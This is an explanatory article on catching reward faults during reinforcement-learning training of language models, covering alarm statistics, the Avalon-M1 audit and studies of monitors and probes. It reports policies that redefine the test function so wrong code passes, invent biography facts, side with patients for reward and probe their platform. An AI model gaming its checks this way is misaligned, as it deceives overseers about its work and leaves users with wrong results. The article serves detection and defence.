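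Suppose that each of 147 environments has ten statistical checks, and that each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at every step. The expected number per step is

$$147 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 1.47.$$

If the checks are independent, 77% of steps produce at least one false alarm. A run of 200 training steps, the number covered by the Avalon-M1 results, would produce about 294 false alarms, nearly as many as the 305 fixes the team made, and people would soon stop reading the alarms. These figures assume that every environment appears at every step, but with 64 groups per step, most of the 147 environments would be absent. It is therefore better to run each check after a fixed number of new groups from its environment.

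To limit the whole system to one false alarm per 100 steps, each check can raise only one per 147,000 steps. There are three common ways to set checks to that rate.

- **Fixed threshold:** The alarm goes off when one value is extreme.
- **Persistence:** The alarm goes off when several values in a row are moderately extreme.
- **Cumulative sum:** The software adds up small deviations and sounds the alarm when their total is large.

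The cumulative sum follows the rule

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

Here $z_t$ is the latest value's distance from its normal level, in standard deviations. The allowance k makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing is wrong. The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 10, and compares all three methods at the same false-alarm rate.

| Method | Average steps to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Average steps to detect a shift of 4 |
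| --- | --- | --- |
| One value above 4.35 | 2,500 | 2.8 |
| Two values in a row above 2.79 | 780 | 2.4 |
| Cumulative sum | 20 | 3.4 |

The methods differ little when a fault is large, but the cumulative sum is far better at finding a small, lasting change.

These figures assume independent, normally distributed noise around a known level. In a real run, successive values are often correlated, because a batch of hard tasks or a slow server can affect several steps. Requiring a deviation to persist before sounding an alarm then prevents fewer false alarms than calculated. The normal level can also change for good reasons. For example, the mean reward should rise as the policy learns, and a cumulative sum will eventually trigger an alarm on that rise. Cumulative sums are better suited to figures that should stay constant, such as the rate of grading errors or the average score that a language-model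 judge gives to a fixed set of saved answers.

### Stopping a run on several signs together

A false alarm wastes a few minutes if it only prompts an inspection, but it can waste days if it stops the run. Verma therefore combines several signs before stopping a run. One is entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the policy nearly always makes the same choice.

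| Signs | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy is low, but scores still vary and held-out results are rising | Warn and save a checkpoint |
| Entropy stays low, scores hardly vary, and held-out results are flat or falling | Stop |
| NaN or infinite values, an extreme change in token probabilities, or format errors only in evaluation | Stop |
| Sudden drift from the starting model, with falling held-out results | Stop or return to an earlier checkpoint |

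The second row requires all three signs because low entropy alone can mean that the policy has settled on a good method. Verma suggests, as a starting point, triggering the entropy warning when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row. That wait is acceptable for a slow decline, which in his experience shows up 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, but it is too long for a grader that has started to accept everything.

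Verma's sample code makes the held-out condition too easy to meet, since it checks only whether the latest evaluation failed to improve. If the model's true accuracy is near 50% and rises by one percentage point between two evaluations, each on a separate set of 500 questions, the measured accuracy will still fail to rise about 38% of the time. Verma also reports that reward and accuracy curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps in his runs, and says that stopping rules should wait longer than that. But his code averages entropy over only three steps and score spread over ten. A safer version would require held-out results to stay flat over several evaluations spanning at least 100 steps.

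A policy that has solved its tasks can meet the same three conditions, because its entropy is low, its scores no longer vary, and its held-out accuracy has reached a ceiling. Stopping is reasonable in that case too, but the code would label it a collapse. Checking the separate shares of all-perfect and all-zero groups would correct the label.

The 32-billion-parameter run that Verma nearly stopped shows how a simpler rule can go wrong. The loss was exactly zero on the 70% of steps with no reward, but he reports that the model was learning steadily on the others. The mean reward on those other steps was 0.48, which shows that the model had something to learn from, but a single average can't show that it was improving.

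Suppose that each step in such a run independently has a 70% chance of zero reward. A rule that stops training after ten zeros in a row would end the run after about 115 steps on average. Requiring 16 in a row would raise the average to about 1,000 steps, but the longer wait wouldn't show whether the zeros come from hard tasks or a broken grader. To find out, the software can automatically submit a reference solution after the first few zeros.

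### The Avalon-M1 audit

Zarov and colleagues audited their environments throughout training. Every one to three days, they extracted a record of each recent session, including its tool results, rewards, errors and why the session ended. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments and included four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it looked for |
| --- | --- |
| Rules for the whole run | Several final results, results accepted after the final one, and non-finite rewards |
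| Health | Sessions lost to errors in the environment or the infrastructure |
| Signatures | Attempts to read the grader's files, look up later versions of the code, download from code-hosting sites or run through the test files, and feedback that resembled a reference answer |
| Scores | Many sessions at one exact score, and the three best sessions in each environment |

A round of 10,000 sessions has about 68 per environment if they are spread evenly. A fault that affects 1% of an environment's sessions would appear in only about half of these rounds. In a round of 100,000 sessions, it would almost always appear at least once, though a check would still have to recognise it. Reviewing the three best sessions in every environment adds up to 441 sessions per round at most, which is a lot of work even though it is a small part of the total.

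The team confirmed every finding in the raw event logs before acting. This matters most for signatures, because the same command can be legitimate in one task and cheating in another. For instance, the team saw agents probing the platform in 25 environments, including in 23 of the 146 sessions in a capture-the-flag environment. Capture-the-flag is a security exercise in which the task is normally to break into a system, so someone has to check whether the agent attacked the intended target or the platform running the exercise.

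The 305 fixes covered 114 environment repositories, and the team made further changes to the shared software. If each environment has one repository, more than three quarters of the environments needed a fix.

If audits happen every few days, the policy can still train on a bad reward between them. The rules for the whole run are simple enough to check at every step, so they can also serve as automatic alarms. The other three checks need more sessions or more judgment, so they are better suited to periodic audits.

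### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to quarantine the environment by removing it from the task list and having the trainer reject its rollouts. In Avalon-M1, rollouts are generated ahead of training and can last more than five hours, so faulty ones may be queued or still running when the alarm goes off. The trainer should keep the rejected rollouts for the investigation.

Quarantining a broken environment is urgent if the trainer chooses environments by how fast their scores change, as Avalon-M1's does. A grader that starts accepting everything makes scores jump, which looks like rapid learning, so the trainer would tend to pick that environment more often. The faulty scores should also be removed from the data the trainer uses to choose environments.

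Next, someone has to find the first affected step, which may be well before the alarm. They can regrade saved rollouts with a trusted grader and compare the results with the recorded scores. If the fault has been present continuously since it began, a binary search over the steps will find its start in about eight tests for a run of 200 steps. A hack that spread gradually has no sharp beginning, so searching the saved text for its earliest use works better. If the grader's version changed at the first affected step, the new code is the likely cause.

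Whether to return to an earlier checkpoint depends on what the policy learned from the faulty scores. An outage that gave zero to every rollout in the affected groups produced no reward signal, so the current model is probably fine, but a hack that earned reward for 50 steps probably changed the policy. Running the current model and the last clean checkpoint on the repaired environment, with 200 attempts each, would measure the damage. At success rates near 50%, a difference of 10 points is about two standard errors.

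The comparison should include other tasks. Zarov and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned reward hacks in coding environments also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by committing sabotage. But going back to an earlier checkpoint discards what the policy has since learned in all the healthy environments, which is a lot to lose over a small fault in one of 147.

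A checkpoint from before the fault also has to exist. Verma recommends copying checkpoints to separate storage and keeping only two on the training machine, because a full disk can crash a run. If the trainer saves one every 20 steps, the two local copies go back at most 40 steps. With a lag of 50 to 100 steps before a problem shows in the curves, both may date from after the fault began, so the older copies in separate storage must be kept too.

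After the repair, the environment should pass four tests before it returns to training:

1. Empty, constant and random answers score about zero, and reference solutions get full marks.
2. Saved rollouts that exploited the fault no longer earn the reward.
3. Saved honest successes still pass. If 100 out of 100 do, the repaired grader rejects fewer than about 3% of such answers, at 95% confidence.
4. The current policy attempts the tasks without training on the results, and someone reads the best attempts in case it has found another exploit.

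The repaired environment should return with a new version number and new baselines for its statistical checks. Otherwise the score change from the repair may set off another alarm.

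## Which reward faults do these checks miss?

Most of these checks look for scores that a healthy run should not produce, so they miss faults where the scores look normal but the behaviour is wrong.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The trained policy circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored 20% higher on average than human players.

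These were ordinary game points, so a range check based on the scoring formula would not have flagged them. A good racing policy might also score 20% above human players. Anyone who watched a race, or logged how often the boat finished, would have seen the problem. According to OpenAI, the score was higher than a player could get by completing the course normally, so a limit based on the task, like the one for GPU kernels, would have caught the fault, but only if someone had calculated it.

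### A loophole that looks like learning

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a similar fault in a coding environment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the policy defined its own `run_tests()` in its answer, that function replaced the real tests, so the policy could write tests that its wrong program would pass.

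A rollout earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 for passing the tests, so a correct solution and a successful hack both earned 3.5. The researchers counted a rollout as a hack if its code passed its own tests but failed the real ones. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if accuracy fell below half its starting level. They ran each setup with ten random seeds, for 400 steps of 256 rollouts. Without intervention, all ten runs counted as hacking.

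*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, gives more detail on how fast this happens. It used three runs of 200 steps for each setup. Before training, the policy hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Hacks became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of responses to held-out problems were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the learned behavior did not depend on one particular name.

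From the reward curve alone, the run would have looked very successful. At the start, the policy solved about 20% of the training problems, for a mean reward of 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1. If 93% of rollouts pass at the end, as in the post's evaluation, the mean is about 3.3 out of 3.5.

Most of the other checks would have found nothing either:

- **Range:** Every score was 0, 0.5 or 3.5, and all three are valid.
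- **Components:** The correctness score was itself wrong, so it had no reason to conflict with the score for compiling.
- **Unanimous groups:** If each rollout passes with a probability of 93%, only 31% of groups of 16 are all perfect, which is lower than in many ordinary runs.
- **Known attempts:** A reference solution passes, and empty, constant and random answers fail, because none of them replaces the tests.

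The best clue to a reward hack is a reward that is too good. A small model that goes from 20% to over 90% on hard problems in a few hundred steps deserves a closer look, and a run without the loophole would show how high the score can get legitimately. But this clue becomes clear only after the hack has spread.

Reading rollouts before training would probably not have helped. At a rate of 0.09%, someone would have to read about 3,300 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a hack attempt. The trainer samples 256 rollouts per step, so an attempt would appear about every four steps. Once hacks make up 20% of rollouts, a random sample of 14 has a 96% chance of containing at least one.

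### Higher scores for less accurate text

Wong and colleagues also trained the policy to write one-paragraph biographies. Its reward combined three scores between 0 and 1: the amount of detail, the share of claims that a Wikipedia extract supported, and the quality of the writing. The loophole was a weight of 2 on detail instead of 1.

| Average score | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with double weight on detail |
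| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With the double weight, the reward rose from 1.26 to 2.42 while correctness fell by half. Full marks for detail required 15 claims, so a typical biography went from four or five claims to 14. The extract supported only one or two of the 14. Some of the others may have been true, because the extract covered only the beginning of each article, but the policy had clearly learned to invent facts.

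Here, separate curves for the components would have revealed the fault, much as held-out accuracy did for Verma's search agent. A single held-out total could have hidden it. The equally weighted sum of the three scores, minus a small penalty for overly simple text, was 0.96 before training and 1.46 after the policy learned to invent facts. Runs without this fault reached at most 1.40. A held-out evaluation therefore has to measure the most important skill separately, because the same fault that raises the reward can also raise a total.

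### What the interventions achieved

Both coding studies used a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected hacks. The trainer then either subtracts a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward or excludes that rollout from the update (screening). The monitors included perfect labels from the real tests, language-model judges, and probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations.

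These are the results in *Steering RL Training*, with three runs for each combination.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect labels | About 0% hacks after training | 0.9% hacks after training |
| Probe trained on this kind of loophole | No run hacked | One run hacked |
| Language-model judge | No run ended above 20% hacks | Two runs hacked |

With perfect labels, the policy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The judge's mistakes did more harm, because it often flagged legitimate code. The post also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the policy to exploit the tests during training and removes this instruction afterwards. This gave modest protection, and results varied widely between runs.

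Three runs are too few to show that a method is reliable. Even if reward hacking occurs in none of the three, the true hacking rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. In the later study, which had ten runs per setup, reward hacking still occurred in most runs when the penalty relied on a language-model judge or on a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception.

Screening with perfect labels also failed in four of the ten later runs. It removed wrong programs that replaced the tests but kept correct programs that did the same. Training therefore continued to reward replacing the tests, and hacks eventually appeared.

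The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time, its errors are random, and the penalty is 3 points. A successful hack then earns, on average,

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt also risks a mistaken penalty. If it solves the problem with probability p and always compiles, it earns an average of 0.2 + 3p. This exceeds the hack's average of 0.8 only if p is above 20%, so hacking still earns more on hard problems. If the penalty is 4 points, a hack earns −0.1 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.1 + 3p, so the honest attempt earns more on every problem. However, the larger penalty does more harm when the monitor flags honest code.

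Training on easier problems made reward hacking less common and delayed it. When the policy started at 49% accuracy on the training set rather than 20%, six of the ten unmonitored runs hacked, compared with all ten before. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking started about 70 steps later on average.

Real monitors don't make random errors. At similar accuracy, the simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than the real ones. A policy can also learn to satisfy a monitor used as a training signal, so the monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy later. If a monitor is part of the reward, someone needs to check the run by a different method.

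Wong and colleagues then combined a stronger judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier problems. This lowered the hack rate in the biography task by 86 percentage points, back to its level before training. They also used a medical task, where the policy earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion. The same changes reduced hacking in that task to the rate in a run without the loophole. They still don't consider monitoring a substitute for careful environment design.

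### How well other methods detect hacks

Four kinds of check can find faults that score statistics miss.

| Method | Best at finding | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out evaluation with a separate grader | Reward that rises without the intended skill | Counts a correct program as a success even if it also replaced the tests |
| Grader with information the policy lacks | Answers that exploit visible tests or a known gap | Has gaps of its own |
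| Reading rollouts | Hacks that nobody expected | Misses rare ones and takes time |
| Behaviour statistics | Sudden changes, such as many programs that define test functions | Requires someone to choose what to count, and honest changes set it off |

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several detection methods on 154 hard programming problems. They tested coding agents that were already trained, so their results don't show how the methods perform during training. The agents could see most of the tests, but the researchers hid up to ten per problem. In 14 cases, a program passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were hacks, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts also passed the hidden tests.

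A check for changes to the test files also gave false alarms. Google's Gemini sometimes deleted the test script, but only after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

Checks that use hidden information can be more precise when the designer knows what to look for. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the same loophole and tested the policy's own test function. They called the function harmful if it accepted a placeholder that always returned 0, rejected the reference solution, or was weaker than the real tests. This check also catches correct programs with rigged tests, which a held-out evaluation counts as successes.

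Language-model judges and probes have known detection rates for some tasks. In the table, the figures from Wong and colleagues predate the monitors' use in training. The figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, come from a comparison by Gabor and colleagues.

| Monitor | Task | Hacks detected | Honest attempts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Programming contests | 83% | 1% |
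| METR's monitor | Longer software and research tasks | 83% | 4.6% |
| Probe trained on the loophole | LeetCode with replaceable tests | 92% | About 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | LeetCode with replaceable tests | 87% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | LeetCode with replaceable tests | 67% | 3.5% |
| Probe trained on unrelated deception | LeetCode with replaceable tests | 51% | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | Medical questions | 14% | 3.2% |
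| Qwen3 235B | Biographies | 29% | 25% |

Detection was much better for code, where the hack is visible in the text, than for flattery or invented facts, which a judge can recognise only if it has the right answer. The rate in the first row is uncertain because it is based on 10 of 12 hacks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. People mainly reviewed programs that at least one method had flagged, so any hacks that every method missed would make the true rate lower.

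Even a good judge produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks. A judge with the rates in the first row flags about eight of them, along with 10 honest rollouts. With METR's rates, it flags about eight hacks and 46 honest rollouts. These false alarms are acceptable if a human reviews each flagged rollout, but if training penalises every flagged rollout, most of the penalties fall on honest ones.

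There is less evidence from outside language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) applied automatic detectors for six kinds of reward hacking to 15,247 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other environments. Its remedies reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but the paper reports that false alarms and changing behaviour make this reduction harder to achieve in practice.

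Neither Gabor and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report how many of the same hacks simple score statistics would have caught. The LeetCode example suggests that score statistics alone would do badly on hacks that earn exactly the same reward as honest work. But they take almost no compute, and they find broken graders and missing scores that a judge reading the rollouts might not notice. It makes sense to run them on every rollout and use the methods that need more compute on a sample.

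### When to take the samples

A run may still develop reward hacking after an early sample shows none. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems with loopholes and noted the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Policies that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that step, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median step for other runs with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%.

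They also built a simulator that tracks how often the policy solves or hacks each problem. After they fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, its average error was 11.3%. It may be useful for comparing training plans, but it needs earlier runs on the same problems and a way to recognise the hack, so it can't predict faults that nobody has discovered.

More rollouts per problem made hacks take over sooner, probably because the policy was more likely to find a rare exploit. Hacks also took over sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. This can fit with the other study, where easier problems helped, because an easy-to-hard order still includes the hard problems and groups them at the end. Correct answers to those problems are rare, so the policy earns little reward there except by hacking.

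Regular sampling is therefore safer than a single inspection at a planned step. Reading 14 random rollouts every ten steps means reading 560 over a 400-step run, which is manageable for short programs. Once hacks make up 20% of rollouts, each sample of 14 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

### Why a missed hack matters after the run

A missed hack can waste a run and may also lead the model to misbehave on other tasks, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. Wong and colleagues list this work among studies that first primed the model to hack, by prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties. Its results therefore show what can happen, but not how often it would follow from a hack that a model discovers by itself.

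*Steering RL Training* mentions two remedies from the Anthropic work. The first, penalising hacks identified with perfect labels, isn't possible for a hack that nobody has noticed. The second, inoculation prompting, stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other situations. In the post's own experiments, inoculation only modestly reduced hacking, but those experiments didn't measure misbehaviour on other tasks, so the two results are compatible.

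Inoculation may be particularly useful for undetected faults because nobody has to identify individual hacks. One of the post's prompts gave passing the tests as the policy's sole objective, without describing the loophole. But the reward would still be wrong, and the policy could still fail to learn the task.
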